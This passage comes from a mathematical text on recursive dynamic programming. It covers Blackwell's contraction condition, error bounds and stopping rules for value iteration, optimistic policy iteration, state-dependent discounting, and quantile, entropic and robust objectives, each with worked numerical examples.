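In practice one rarely compares two arbitrary valuations. David Blackwell's work of 1965 on discounted problems supplies a simpler test, which looks only at what happens when the future improves by the same amount everywhere. An RDP satisfies Blackwell's condition if V contains v + λ whenever it contains v, for every constant λ ≥ 0, and some β below 1 gives

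B(x, a, v + λ) ≤ B(x, a, v) + βλ

for every state and feasible action. Raising all future values by λ then raises today's value by at most βλ.

Since v never exceeds w + ‖v − w‖,

B(x, a, v) ≤ B(x, a, w + ‖v − w‖) ≤ B(x, a, w) + β ‖v − w‖.

The first inequality follows from monotonicity and the second from Blackwell's condition with λ = ‖v − w‖. Exchanging v and w gives the contraction inequality.

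Without monotonicity, Blackwell's condition does not guarantee a contraction. For example, 2v(1) − 1.5v(2) satisfies the condition because it rises by only 0.5λ when both values rise by λ, but it is not a contraction because it rises by 2 when v(1) alone rises by 1. RDPs are monotone by definition, so for them the condition is sufficient for contraction. It is also necessary, because applying the contraction inequality to v + λ and v gives Blackwell's condition.

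The test is quick to apply to the Leontief aggregator min{r, βm}, which is not linear. Here m is the expected value of v. Adding λ to v adds βλ to βm, so the minimum rises by at most βλ. State-dependent discounting also passes the test if every factor β(x, a, x′) is at most some constant b < 1, because adding λ to v then raises the aggregator by at most bλ.

An order interval such as [0, 10] does not satisfy the requirement on V, since 10 + λ lies outside it. If the formula for B makes sense for all functions, one can verify Blackwell's condition on that larger space and obtain the contraction inequality, which then also holds for functions in the interval.

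### What the modulus buys in computation

Let v_k = T^k v₀ be the result of k rounds of value function iteration. Under contraction its error satisfies

‖v_k − v*‖ ≤ β^k ‖v₀ − v*‖.

The starting function can be any member of V, whereas the proof for globally stable problems in the previous section started from the lifetime value of some policy. Convergence is much slower when β is close to 1. Reducing the error bound a thousandfold takes 66 rounds at β = 0.9 and 688 at β = 0.99.

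This inequality contains the unknown v*, so it cannot tell a program when to stop. The change in the last round can. Since v* = Tv* and v_k = Tv_{k−1},

‖v* − v_k‖ ≤ ‖Tv* − Tv_k‖ + ‖Tv_k − Tv_{k−1}‖ ≤ β ‖v* − v_k‖ + β ‖v_k − v_{k−1}‖,

and solving for the error gives

‖v* − v_k‖ ≤ β/(1 − β) · ‖v_k − v_{k−1}‖.

The user ultimately wants a policy. Let σ be greedy for v_k. Then T_σ v_k = Tv_k, and the same steps with v_σ in place of v* bound ‖v_σ − v_k‖ by the same quantity. Adding the two bounds gives

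‖v* − v_σ‖ ≤ 2β/(1 − β) · ‖v_k − v_{k−1}‖.

The factor in front is 18 at β = 0.9 and 198 at β = 0.99. The policy therefore loses at most 1 in every state if iteration stops once the last change is below 1/18 (about 0.056) in the first case and 1/198 (about 0.005) in the second.

When the starting function is the lifetime value of some policy, the factor can be halved. In that case v_k ≤ v_σ ≤ v*, as the previous section showed, so the loss from σ cannot exceed the error in v_k, and the factors fall to 9 and 99.

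In the worker's problem, the iteration starts from 60, the value of rejecting every offer. The change is 140 in the first round, then 41, 18.45 and 8.3. The factor of 18 guarantees a loss below 1 after eleven rounds, and the factor of 9 after ten, but the greedy policy is already optimal after the first round. These bounds are cautious because they allow for errors shrinking by only a tenth each round. Here the value of an offer of 20 is exact from the first round on, and the error at an offer of 10 falls by 55 percent each round.

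A round can also be made cheaper without changing the number of rounds. Ma and Stachurski (2019), in *Dynamic Programming Deconstructed*, study rearrangements of the Bellman equation, including the one behind Q-factors. The worker's problem has a useful one. Let g be the expected value of the next offer. Offers are independent, so g is a single number, and it solves

g = ½ max{100, 6 + 0.9g} + ½ · 200.

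The solution is about 187.3, and 6 + 0.9 · 187.3 gives the 174.5 found before. Iterating on g from 60 gives 150, 170.5 and so on, which are the averages of the two values that ordinary value function iteration produces in the same rounds. With a hundred possible wages, g would still be one number. Ma and Stachurski show in general that either iteration can reproduce the other's iterates in the same number of rounds, so they differ only in the computation each round requires.

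### Optimistic policy iteration

Most of the computation in a round of value function iteration is the maximization. If a household chooses among 200 levels of saving in each state, applying T requires 200 evaluations of B per state, while applying T_σ requires one. Optimistic policy iteration therefore applies T_σ m times for each maximization. The first application requires no further evaluations, because T_σ v = Tv when σ is greedy for v, so a round with m = 40 requires 239 evaluations per state instead of 200.

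Write W_m v for the result of one round. If v₀ ≤ Tv₀, then

T^k v₀ ≤ W_m^k v₀ ≤ T^{km} v₀ for every k.

So k rounds of optimistic policy iteration make at least as much progress as k rounds of value function iteration, and at most as much as km rounds.

To prove this, take any v with v ≤ Tv and let σ be greedy for v. Then v ≤ T_σ v, and monotonicity gives v ≤ T_σ v ≤ T_σ² v ≤ ⋯. Hence Tv = T_σ v ≤ T_σ^m v = W_m v. Since T_σ ≤ T pointwise, we also have W_m v ≤ T^m v. Moreover, W_m v ≤ T_σ W_m v ≤ T W_m v, so W_m v satisfies the same assumption as v and the argument can be repeated. Now let u = W_m^k v₀ and suppose T^k v₀ ≤ u ≤ T^{km} v₀. Then T^{k+1} v₀ ≤ Tu ≤ W_m u ≤ T^m u ≤ T^{(k+1)m} v₀.

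Every lifetime value v₀ satisfies v₀ ≤ Tv₀. Under Blackwell's condition, one can also obtain such a v₀ by subtracting a large enough constant λ from an arbitrary function v, if V permits it. Lowering v by λ lowers Tv by at most βλ, so λ ≥ max(v − Tv)/(1 − β) is enough. When v₀ ≤ Tv₀, the optimistic valuations lie between T^k v₀ and v*, so they also satisfy the error bound β^k ‖v₀ − v*‖.

The upper inequality might suggest choosing m as large as possible, but that is a mistake. Once T_σ^m v is close to the lifetime value of σ, further applications add cost and almost no information. QuantEcon timed the trade-off on a savings problem in which a household consumes part of its wealth and earns interest on the rest. The running time was lowest near m = 40, about six times faster than value function iteration, and then rose linearly in m. (Utility in this problem has no upper bound, so the contraction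 holds in a weighted norm.)

Ma and Stachurski report that users can typically tune optimistic policy iteration to outperform both of the methods it combines, value function iteration and Howard policy iteration. The best m depends on the hardware as well as the problem. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings II* notes that value function iteration takes many small steps in sequence, which are hard to run in parallel. Howard policy iteration takes a few computationally heavy steps that a graphics processor can parallelize effectively. The speed ranking of the algorithms may therefore differ between machines.

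### When one step can expand the gap

A contracting RDP has to shrink the largest gap in a single step. Some stable problems do so only over several steps. To capture them, replace the single number β by weights that record which future states matter for which present ones. An RDP is eventually contracting if there is a nonnegative function L(x, a, x′) such that

|B(x, a, v) − B(x, a, w)| ≤ Σ_x′ L(x, a, x′) |v(x′) − w(x′)|

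and, for every policy σ, the matrix L_σ with entries L(x, σ(x), x′) has spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It is below 1 exactly when the powers of the matrix tend to zero.

Applying the inequality k times gives

|T_σ^k v − T_σ^k w| ≤ L_σ^k |v − w|

in every state. When k is large enough, the rows of L_σ^k all sum to less than 1, and T_σ^k is an ordinary contraction. If V is closed, T_σ^k has a unique fixed point u. Since T_σ^k(T_σ u) = T_σ(T_σ^k u) = T_σ u, the function T_σ u is a fixed point of T_σ^k too, so it must equal u. The iterates of T_σ converge to u because, taken k at a time, they are iterates of a contraction. Hence every eventually contracting RDP on a closed V is globally stable.

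The problem of the driver who pays tolls on the way to a destination d has no discounting. Every function in its value space has v(d) = 0, so gaps at d are always zero and L(x, a, x′) can be 0 when x′ = d. Let L(x, a, x′) = 1 if action a leads to x′ and x′ is not d, and 0 otherwise. Every route reaches d in at most as many steps as there are places on the map, so some power of L_σ is zero and the spectral radius is 0.

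### Two discount factors, one above 1

Let there be two states, with discount factor 1.05 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. Suppose that each state follows with probability one half, whatever the current state. Then

L = [0.525, 0.525; 0.4, 0.4],

with one row per current state. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 0.925, so the spectral radius is 0.925, the average of the two discount factors. One step can expand a gap: if v and w differ by 1 in both states, they differ by 1.05 in state 1 after one application. After two applications the gap there is 1.05 · 0.925 = 0.971, and the operator contracts in two steps. With a reward of 1 in each period, the lifetime values are 15 in state 1 and 11.67 in state 2.

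If state 1 instead persists with probability 0.99 and state 2 is unchanged, the first row of L becomes [1.0395, 0.0105] and the spectral radius rises to 1.046. The discounted sum of a reward of 1 in every period is then infinite. The equation v = 1 + Lv still has exactly one solution, but it is −21.9 in state 1 and −12.9 in state 2, so it cannot be the lifetime value of a stream of positive rewards.

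An average discount factor below 1 is not enough when patience is persistent. In this example, the radius reaches 1 when state 1 persists with probability 6/7, or about 0.857. At a persistence of 0.87, the long-run average discount factor is 0.998, but the radius is 1.004. Long spells in state 1 compound the factor 1.05, so the expected product of the discount factors grows.

The definition requires a radius below 1 for every policy. A single policy that violates this can leave the Bellman equation without a solution, as in the following example. In state 1, the controller chooses between "mix", which gives persistence 0.5, and "stay", which gives 0.99. The reward is 1 in each period under either choice. At the lifetime value of "mix", (15, 11.67), staying for one period is worth 16.7 in state 1, so the greedy policy is "stay". At the fixed point of "stay", (−21.9, −12.9), mixing is worth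 −17.3 and staying −21.9, so the greedy policy is "mix". Howard policy iteration therefore alternates between the two policies forever.

### State-dependent discounting

For Markov decision processes whose discount factor varies, the natural choice is

L(x, a, x′) = β(x, a, x′) P(x, a, x′).

If L_σ has spectral radius below 1 for every policy σ, the process is eventually contracting on the set of all functions, and the stability theorem applies in full. With r_σ the rewards under σ, the lifetime value of σ is

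v_σ = r_σ + L_σ r_σ + L_σ² r_σ + ⋯ = (I − L_σ)⁻¹ r_σ.

The first section turned such problems into ordinary Markov decision processes when every discount factor was below some b < 1. The spectral condition does not require that bound.

Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, list models of monetary policy in which temporary discount factors above 1 push the interest rate to its lower limit of zero. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo use a factor of 1.02 in their study of government spending. In a model by Hills and colleagues, the factor follows a random process that regularly exceeds 1. When that process is approximated with fifteen states, the factors range from 0.95 to 1.04 and the spectral radius is 0.9996, just low enough for the optimality results to hold. Errors that shrink at that rate take roughly 1,700 iterations to halve.

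The condition is easy to check in these models because the controller's actions do not influence the discount factor. Let the state be a pair (y, z), where z moves to z′ with probability Q(z, z′) whatever the controller does, and the discount factor is β(z). Checking the single matrix with entries β(z)Q(z, z′) then shows whether the condition holds for every policy, because each row of L_σ^k sums to the expected product of the next k discount factors, which depends on the starting z but not on σ. For example, a shop that can stock up to 40 items and faces two possible interest rates has about 10⁹⁹ policies, and all of them can be covered by checking one two-by-two matrix.

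Stachurski and Zhang state the condition without matrices, so it also covers infinite state spaces. Their condition, eventual discounting, requires that for some number of periods n, the expected product of the first n discount factors is below 1 from every starting state z, by a margin that does not depend on z. In the two-state example with equal probabilities, n = 1 fails because the discount factor is 1.05 in one state, but n = 2 works because the largest expected product is 0.971. If the discount factors are independent over time, the condition reduces to a mean below 1, regardless of their variance.

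Under eventual discounting and some continuity assumptions, Stachurski and Zhang prove that an optimal policy exists, that value function iteration converges from every bounded continuous starting function, and that Howard policy iteration converges too. The operator may no longer shrink the largest gap in every step, but this depends on how the gaps are scaled. If one divides the gap in state 1 by 1.05 and the gap in state 2 by 0.8, the operator in the example shrinks the larger of the two by the factor 0.925 in every step.

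The condition is also close to necessary. Suppose every reward is positive and v is a positive solution of v = r_σ + L_σ v. Since L_σ is a nonnegative matrix, it has a nonnegative, nonzero left eigenvector u for its spectral radius s. Multiplying the equation by u gives u·v = u·r_σ + s(u·v). Both u·v and u·r_σ are positive, so s must be below 1. A policy with positive rewards therefore has a positive, finite lifetime value only if its spectral radius is below 1.

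### A matrix in place of the modulus

The proof of eventual contraction passes through some power of the operator, and nothing in it says which power or how large the remaining error is. Toda (2021), in *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting*, avoids powers by measuring the distance between two functions with a list of numbers instead of a single one. Let z take the values 1 to I, and let d_i(v, w) be the largest gap between v and w over all y when z = i. Toda calls T a generalized contraction if

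d(Tv, Tw) ≤ K d(v, w)

holds entry by entry for some nonnegative matrix K with spectral radius below 1. A theorem that Perov proved for differential equations then gives a unique fixed point and convergence from every starting point. The error falls at least as fast as a constant times b^n, for any b between the spectral radius and 1. When I = 1, this is Banach's theorem.

Blackwell's condition carries over as well. Instead of adding one constant to v, we add a constant c_i ≥ 0 wherever z = i. If T is monotone and T(v + c) ≤ Tv + Kc for every such c, then T is a generalized contraction, by the two-line argument given above for a single constant. Suppose z moves from i to j with probability p_ij, and the discount factor for that move is β_ij. Then adding c raises the objective by Σ_j p_ij β_ij c_j whatever the action, so K has entries p_ij β_ij and only its spectral radius remains to be checked.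 The set of values for y can be infinite.

The stopping rule survives in matrix form. Repeating the earlier derivation with K in place of β gives

d(v*, v_k) ≤ (I − K)⁻¹ K d(v_k, v_{k−1}),

where I now stands for the identity matrix, and twice the right-hand side bounds the loss from the greedy policy. In the two-state example with equal probabilities, (I − K)⁻¹ K = K/0.075. A last change of at most 0.01 in both states puts the value within 0.14 of the truth in state 1 and within 0.107 in state 2. The bound is looser in state 1, where the controller is more patient and errors about the future weigh more.

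Toda applies the same principle to two problems where the difficulty has a source other than patience. In a savings problem, the operator can be expanding even if the household's discount factor is constant and below 1, because the return on wealth is sometimes high. The matrix entries are p_ij times the expected product of the discount factor and the return. In an asset-pricing problem, the entries are p_ij times a stochastic discount factor and dividend growth, and the price-dividend ratio is finite if and only if the spectral radius is below 1.

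Some stable problems have no such matrix. For the aggregator √v on the positive numbers, iteration converges to the fixed point 1 from every starting point, so the problem is globally stable. But the slopes of √v and all its iterates grow without limit near 0, so no number L satisfies the inequality and no power of the operator is a contraction in the usual distance. Such cases require conditions based on order and curvature instead of distance.

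## Risk-sensitive, quantile and robust objectives

Replacing the expectation in a Markov decision process with a median, a worst case or an exponential average makes the aggregator nonlinear in v, but it can still be a contraction. Each of these rules rises by exactly c when every future value rises by c, and the contraction proof needs little beyond this property and discounting.

### Two properties that give a contraction

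A certainty equivalent in the strict sense is a monotone rule R that is cash-invariant, meaning that R(Z + c) = R(Z) + c for every bounded random future value Z and constant c. People in finance use −R and call it a risk measure.

Neither monotonicity nor cash-invariance implies the other. The mean minus 0.2 times the variance is cash-invariant but not monotone. A lottery that pays 20 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has mean 12 and variance 96, so its value under this rule is −7.2, which is less than the value of 0 for receiving nothing for certain.

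Now put a certainty equivalent into the additive aggregator,

B(x, a, v) = r(x, a) + β R(x, a, v),

where R(x, a, v) applies the rule to the value of the next state, given x and a. Let V contain all functions on a finite state space. Monotonicity of R makes B monotone, and cash invariance gives

B(x, a, v + λ) = r(x, a) + β [R(x, a, v) + λ] = B(x, a, v) + βλ,

which is Blackwell's condition with modulus β. Every finite RDP of this form with β below 1 is therefore contracting, and the stability theorem gives it an optimal policy. The error bounds for value function iteration are the same as in a Markov decision process with the same β.

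The proof still works if the rule differs between states and actions. A weighted average of certainty equivalents is again a certainty equivalent, and so is the lower of two. The proof uses only half of cash invariance, namely that raising every outcome by λ ≥ 0 raises the result by at most λ. The Kreps–Porteus rule can violate even this condition.

### One gamble under five rules

A problem with three states, s, g and b, shows how much the rules can differ. The discount factor is 0.9. In state g the controller receives 2 per period forever, for a discounted total of 20, and in state b it receives nothing forever. In state s the controller receives 1 and chooses between "safe", which leads back to s, and "gamble", which leads to g with probability 0.6 and to b with probability 0.4.

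Playing safe for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Gambling is worth 1 + 0.9m, where m is the certainty equivalent of a lottery between 20 and 0. So gambling is optimal when m is at least 10. (Every rule below gives 0 for a future worth 0, so by cash invariance it gives c for a future worth c for certain.)

| Rule | R(Z) | m | Value of gambling | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[Z] | 12 | 11.8 | gamble |
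| Entropic, θ = −0.1 | (1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)] | 7.31 | 7.58 | safe |
| Quantile, τ = 0.5 | smallest y with P(Z ≤ y) ≥ τ | 20 | 19 | gamble |
| Quantile, τ = 0.4 | as above | 0 | 1 | safe |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.5 | average of the τ-quantiles over τ from 0 to α | 4 | 4.6 | safe |
| Worst case, chance of g anywhere in [0.4, 0.8] | lowest E[Z] over the allowed distributions | 8 | 8.2 | safe |

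The entropic equivalent is −10 · ln(0.6e⁻² + 0.4) = 7.31. The controller switches at the θ where this equivalent equals 10. With y = e^(10θ), that condition becomes 0.6y² − y + 0.4 = 0, which has roots 1 and 2/3. The root 1 corresponds to θ = 0, where the formula is undefined, so the switch comes at θ = −0.1 · ln 1.5 ≈ −0.0405. A controller with θ closer to zero than that gambles.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst α-fraction of outcomes. At α = 0.5, that fraction of this lottery consists of the 0.4 probability of getting 0 and 0.1 of the probability of getting 20, so the CVaR is 0.1 · 20/0.5 = 4. At α = 0.8, the CVaR is 10 and the controller is indifferent. Under the worst-case rule, the controller is indifferent when the lowest possible chance of getting 20 is 0.5.

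The quantile instead jumps from one value to another. The lottery is worth 0 for τ up to 0.4 and 20 for any larger τ. Raising the prize in g from 20 to 2,000 would not change the 0.4-quantile, and turning b into a loss of 2,000 would not change the 0.5-quantile.

For a normally distributed Z, the entropic equivalent equals the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, so a negative θ penalizes variance. Because the penalty applies to future value and not to each period's reward, the controller also cares whether luck persists. Suppose each period pays 2 or 0, decided either by a single fair coin toss for all future periods or by a fresh toss in each period. At β = 0.9 both schemes have an expected discounted value of 10, so a controller who maximizes expected discounted reward is indifferent between them. At θ = −0.1 the single toss has a certainty equivalent of 5.66. With fresh tosses, cash invariance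 allows each payment to be valued separately at its certainty equivalent of 0.95, for a total of 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.50.

### Concave, coherent and continuous rules

Three further properties distinguish the rules. A certainty equivalent is concave if R(λZ + (1 − λ)Z′) is at least λR(Z) + (1 − λ)R(Z′) for every λ between 0 and 1, so mixing two equally valued lotteries never lowers the value. It is coherent if it is concave and R(λZ) = λR(Z) for every λ > 0, meaning that scaling a lottery scales its value by the same factor. It is continuous if R(Zₙ) tends to R(Z) whenever a uniformly bounded sequence Zₙ tends to Z with probability one.

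| Rule | Concave | Coherent | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic, θ < 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Quantile | no | no | no |
| Conditional value at risk | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case over finitely many models | yes | yes | yes |
| Lowest possible outcome | yes | yes | no |

In the row for finitely many models, any event with probability zero under the reference distribution must also have probability zero under each model. The interval [0.4, 0.8] in the gamble counts as two models, because the lowest expectation always occurs at an endpoint.

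The entropic rule is not coherent because it becomes more cautious as the stakes grow. At θ = −0.1, doubling the prize in the gamble from 20 to 40 raises the certainty equivalent only from 7.31 to 8.89. A value of θ can therefore be interpreted only if the unit of value is known.

The median shows that quantiles are not concave. A lottery that pays 20 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has a median of 20. The average of two independent copies pays 20 with probability 0.36, 10 with probability 0.48 and 0 with probability 0.16, so its median is only 10. In finance, the popular risk measure value at risk is minus a quantile, so diversification raises it in this example. According to QuantEcon, people introduced CVaR because of such defects.

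Value at risk also jumps, because a small shift in probability can move it by the full gap between two outcomes. Let U be uniform on [0, 1], and let Zₙ be 0 when U ≤ 0.4 − 1/n and 20 otherwise. For every n ≥ 3, the chance of 0 is below 0.4, so the 0.4-quantile is 20. In the limit, the chance of 0 is exactly 0.4 and the quantile is 0.

The jump causes no problem in a finite RDP, because the probabilities for each state and action are fixed and the quantile then moves by no more than the largest change in v. With a continuum of actions, there may be no best action. Suppose a payment a between 0 and 1 lowers the chance of state b to 0.5 − 0.2a. The 0.4-quantile is 20 if a is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For any payment above 0.5, a smaller payment still above 0.5 is better, so there is no best payment.

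### Quantile preferences

Economists have nevertheless developed a full dynamic theory for quantiles. In the model of de Castro and Galvao (2019), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, an agent maximizes the τ-quantile of the stream of future utilities, for a fixed τ between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation, in the form that *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) uses, is

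v(x, e) = sup over y in Γ(x, e) of { u(x, y, e) + δ Q_τ[v(φ(x, y, e′), e′)] }.

Here e is the current shock, e′ the next one, y the choice, δ the discount factor and φ the rule that produces the next state. Q_τ is the τ-quantile given current information. The aggregator is the additive one with a quantile in place of the expectation.

Unlike expectations, quantiles are not linear and do not obey a law of iterated expectations. Because the second property fails, a recursive agent, who applies the quantile period by period, can reach a value far from the quantile of the total. Suppose a lottery leads with probability 0.6 to a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and with probability 0.4 to 0. Working backwards with medians, the gamble is worth 20, and a 0.6 chance of 20 is again worth 20. But the overall chance of receiving 20 is only 0.36, so the median of the final outcome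 is 0.

De Castro and Galvao still recover the standard results, which *Smoothed GMM for quantile models* (2017) summarizes. The preferences are dynamically consistent, so a plan that is best today remains best tomorrow. The principle of optimality holds, and a fixed-point argument yields the value function. The Euler equation, which links consumption in adjacent periods, also has a quantile version. The usual version sets the expectation of δR′u′(c′)/u′(c) equal to 1, where R′ is the gross return on savings and u′ is marginal utility. The quantile version replaces the expectation with the τ-quantile.

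Quantiles are easier to work with than expectations in one respect, because the τ-quantile of an increasing, continuous function of a random variable is the function evaluated at the variable's τ-quantile. Consider a household with utility √c and discount factor δ = 0.9, whose savings earn a return of 0.9 or 1.2 with equal probability, independently over time. Lifetime value rises with wealth, so the household acts as though the return were always its τ-quantile. With a certain return R, the best plan is to consume the fraction 1 − δ²R of wealth each period. A household with τ at or below 0.5 therefore consumes 27.1 percent of its wealth each period, and one with a higher τ consumes 2.8 percent. Under expected utility, the household consumes 15.4 percent. Nunes (2022), in *Dynamic Economics with Quantile and General Operator Preferences for Additive Aggregators*, applies quantile preferences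 to five standard economic models, obtains closed-form value functions for the consumption problem, and extends the theory to more general operators.

The same fact explains the quantile literature's common claim that its preferences separate attitude to risk from willingness to shift consumption over time. With additive expected utility, the curvature of u fixes both. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025), which applies quantile preferences to US monetary policy, calls this a well-documented weakness of the standard model. Under quantile preferences, an increasing transformation of wealth never changes the ranking of two wealth lotteries, so curvature affects only the timing of consumption, and τ alone determines the attitude to risk. De Castro and Galvao estimated a consumption model and found that the discount factor and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution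 differed across quantiles.

*Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* (de Castro and Galvao, 2018) derives quantile preferences from axioms, partly to separate an agent's tastes from their beliefs. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) allows finite or connected sets of choices and shocks, and lets shocks as well as choices determine the next state. The principle of optimality still holds with both changes. The Blackwell argument already gives existence for finite problems. These papers add results for continuous choices, where jumps in the quantile are an obstacle.

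### Risk aversion as an adversary

The entropic rule has a second reading, in which the controller is neutral towards risk but distrusts the probabilities. To derive it, take θ < 0, let p be the distribution of the next state, and let m be the entropic equivalent of v under p. Define a tilted distribution

q*(x′) = p(x′) exp(θ(v(x′) − m)).

Its entries sum to 1 by the definition of m. Since θ is negative, it gives extra weight to states with low value. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

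v(x′) = m − (1/|θ|) ln(q*(x′)/p(x′)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x′) ln(q(x′)/p(x′)) measures how far a distribution q lies from p. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Take any q that gives no weight to states that p rules out, average the equation for v under q, and add KL(q‖p)/|θ| to both sides:

Σ q(x′) v(x′) + KL(q‖p)/|θ| = m + KL(q‖q*)/|θ|.

The right-hand side is never below m and equals m only at q = q*. Therefore

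(1/θ) ln Σ p(x′) exp(θv(x′)) = min over q of { Σ q(x′) v(x′) + KL(q‖p)/|θ| }.

On the right-hand side, an adversary chooses the distribution to hurt the controller and incurs a penalty for moving away from p. The penalty for a given deviation grows as |θ| shrinks, so when |θ| is small the controller in effect trusts the model. For θ > 0 the minimum becomes a maximum and the penalty changes sign, so a helper who chooses the distribution in the controller's favour replaces the adversary.

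At θ = −0.1, the adversary lowers the chance of g in the gamble from 0.6 to 0.6e⁻²/0.4812, or about 0.169. The expected value falls to 3.37 and the penalty is 3.94, which add up to the 7.31 found before. At the switching point θ = −0.0405, the adversary lowers the chance to exactly 0.4. The expected value is 8 and the penalty is 2, so the gamble is worth 10. The worst-case rule with the interval [0.4, 0.8] also uses a chance of 0.4 but adds no penalty, so it values the gamble at 8.

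Since both sides are equal for every v, they produce the same Bellman equation and the same optimal policies. Someone who knows p and observes only the controller's choices cannot tell dislike of risk from distrust of the model. The interpretation matters mainly for deciding what value of θ is reasonable. Early work on the risk-sensitive interpretation includes papers by Jacobson in 1973 and Whittle in 1981. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent later developed the robust interpretation for economics.

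The duality extends beyond the entropic rule. Föllmer and Schied proved in 2002 that any concave certainty equivalent that depends only on the distribution of Z is the infimum, over distributions Q, of the expectation of Z under Q plus a penalty that depends on Q. The adversary, who chooses Q, may change the probabilities of events but may not give positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the reference model. For CVaR, the penalty is zero if Q multiplies no probability by more than 1/α, and infinite otherwise. In the gamble with α = 0.5, the adversary doubles the chance of b from 0.4 to 0.8, so the CVaR is 0.2 · 20 = 4. Quantiles are not concave, so they have no representation of this kind.

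### The max–inf Bellman equation

More generally, the adversary may influence rewards as well as probabilities. QuantEcon writes the Bellman equation as

v(x) = max over a in Γ(x) of inf over d in D(x, a) of B(x, a, d, v),

where d is the adversary's move from a nonempty set D(x, a). The controller chooses a knowing that the adversary will respond. Four conditions are sufficient for the results of the stability theorem. They must hold for every state, every feasible action and every move of the adversary:

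- B is increasing in v;
- some function v₁ and some ε > 0 satisfy v₁(x) + ε ≤ B(x, a, d, v₁);
- some function v₂ ≥ v₁ satisfies B(x, a, d, v₂) ≤ v₂(x);
- B is concave in v.

Let V be the order interval [v₁, v₂] and define B̂(x, a, v) as the infimum of B(x, a, d, v) over d. The bounds ensure that B̂ maps V into itself, and B̂ is concave in v because it is an infimum of concave functions. QuantEcon then uses a theorem on monotone concave operators to prove global stability, so the RDP (Γ, V, B̂) has an optimal policy.

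When the adversary affects a discounted problem with B(x, a, d, v) = r(x, a, d) + β Σ v(x′) P(x, a, d, x′), the constants v₁ = (r₁ − ε)/(1 − β) and v₂ = r₂/(1 − β) are suitable bounds, where r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest rewards. This covers robust control, in which the controller knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and that set can be arbitrary. It also covers the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which one can treat as a reward that depends on the adversary's choice.

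But concavity is not needed here. Adding λ to v adds βλ for every d, and so also to the infimum. Blackwell's condition therefore holds, and the problem is contracting with modulus β. The four conditions are useful for aggregators that do not contract. For example, suppose there is one state and one action, with B = d√v and V = [0.04, 4], and the adversary picks d between 1 and 2. All four conditions hold. The adversary always picks 1, which leaves the aggregator √v from the earlier sections. The value is 1, although this aggregator is not a contraction, because its slope is 2.5 at the bottom of the interval.

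The adversary in these equations can choose a different model in every period, so the robust value can be lower than the worst case over a single fixed model. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, the controller does not know which, and the controller receives 1 if the first toss is heads and another 1 if the second is tails. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is 1 under either model. The recursive adversary uses 0.3 for the first toss and 0.7 for the second, which lowers the value to 0.6. The robust RDP is therefore too pessimistic for a controller who is sure that the coin stays the same.

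### Job search and investment

For an unemployed worker, waiting is a gamble and accepting an offer gives a certain income, so caution should make the worker less choosy. This holds for the worker from the earlier sections, who gets offers of 10 or 20. Accepting a 10 is worth 100, and accepting a 20 is worth 200. Declining a 10 once is worth 6 + 0.9R, where R is the certainty equivalent of a coin toss between 100 and 200. Under the quantile rule, R is 100 for τ up to 0.5, so declining is worth 96 and the worker accepts. For higher τ, R is 200, so declining is worth 186 and the worker holds out for 20. Under the entropic rule, the worker declines a 10 if θ is above about −0.156.

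QuantEcon computes both versions for a richer model. The logarithm of the wage offer follows an autoregressive process with persistence 0.9 and volatility 0.2, unemployment pay is 1, and β is 0.98. With quantile preferences and 100 possible wages, the reservation wage, the lowest offer the worker accepts, rises with τ because a worker with a higher τ judges further search by its better outcomes. With the entropic rule and the same parameters on a grid of 200 wages, the reservation wage rises with θ. It is almost equal to the risk-neutral reservation wage when θ is near zero, and a negative θ lowers both it and the value of continuing to search.

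The investment model has a continuous choice. A firm with capital k and productivity z produces min{zk^0.3, 1000} and invests an amount i between 0 and 1.5 times its output. Its profit for the period is output minus i. A tenth of the capital depreciates, so next period's capital is i + 0.9k. Log productivity has persistence 0.9 and volatility 0.2, and β is 0.95. Since i cannot be negative, the firm cannot sell capital. QuantEcon finds that, even without risk aversion, such a firm invests less at intermediate levels of capital than one that can sell, because waiting has option value.

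QuantEcon adds risk aversion by replacing the expectation with an equal-weighted average of the mean and the 0.05-quantile. In the gamble, this rule gives ½ · 12 + ½ · 0 = 6. The risk-averse firm invests less than the risk-neutral firm at both productivity levels plotted. Under the same simulated shocks, it also holds less capital throughout, and the gap is largest when productivity is high.

A manager who distrusts the productivity process can be modeled as facing an adversary who distorts that process subject to a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Duality turns this into the entropic problem, which QuantEcon solves for θ = −0.05 and θ = −0.5. A more distrustful manager invests less at every level of capital.

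The entropic rule is continuous, so with bounded output an optimal policy exists even when the firm can choose any amount in its range. The mixture with a quantile can be discontinuous, so QuantEcon's theorem for continuous choices does not cover it. An optimal policy still exists for the computed model because a computer stores only finitely many numbers, which makes that model a finite RDP.

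## Epstein–Zin preferences and other cases without contraction

The contraction proof in the previous section rests on cash invariance. The Kreps–Porteus rule lacks this property, yet it belongs to one of the most widely used objectives in economics, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin popularized in 1989:

B(x, a, v) = {(1 − β) c(x, a)^α + β m^α}^(1/α), with m = (Σ v(x′)^γ P(x, a, x′))^(1/γ).

Here c(x, a) > 0 is consumption, V is the set of strictly positive functions, β lies between 0 and 1, and α and γ are nonzero and at most 1. The weights 1 − β and β add up to 1, so value is measured in units of consumption, and consuming 4 in every period has value 4.

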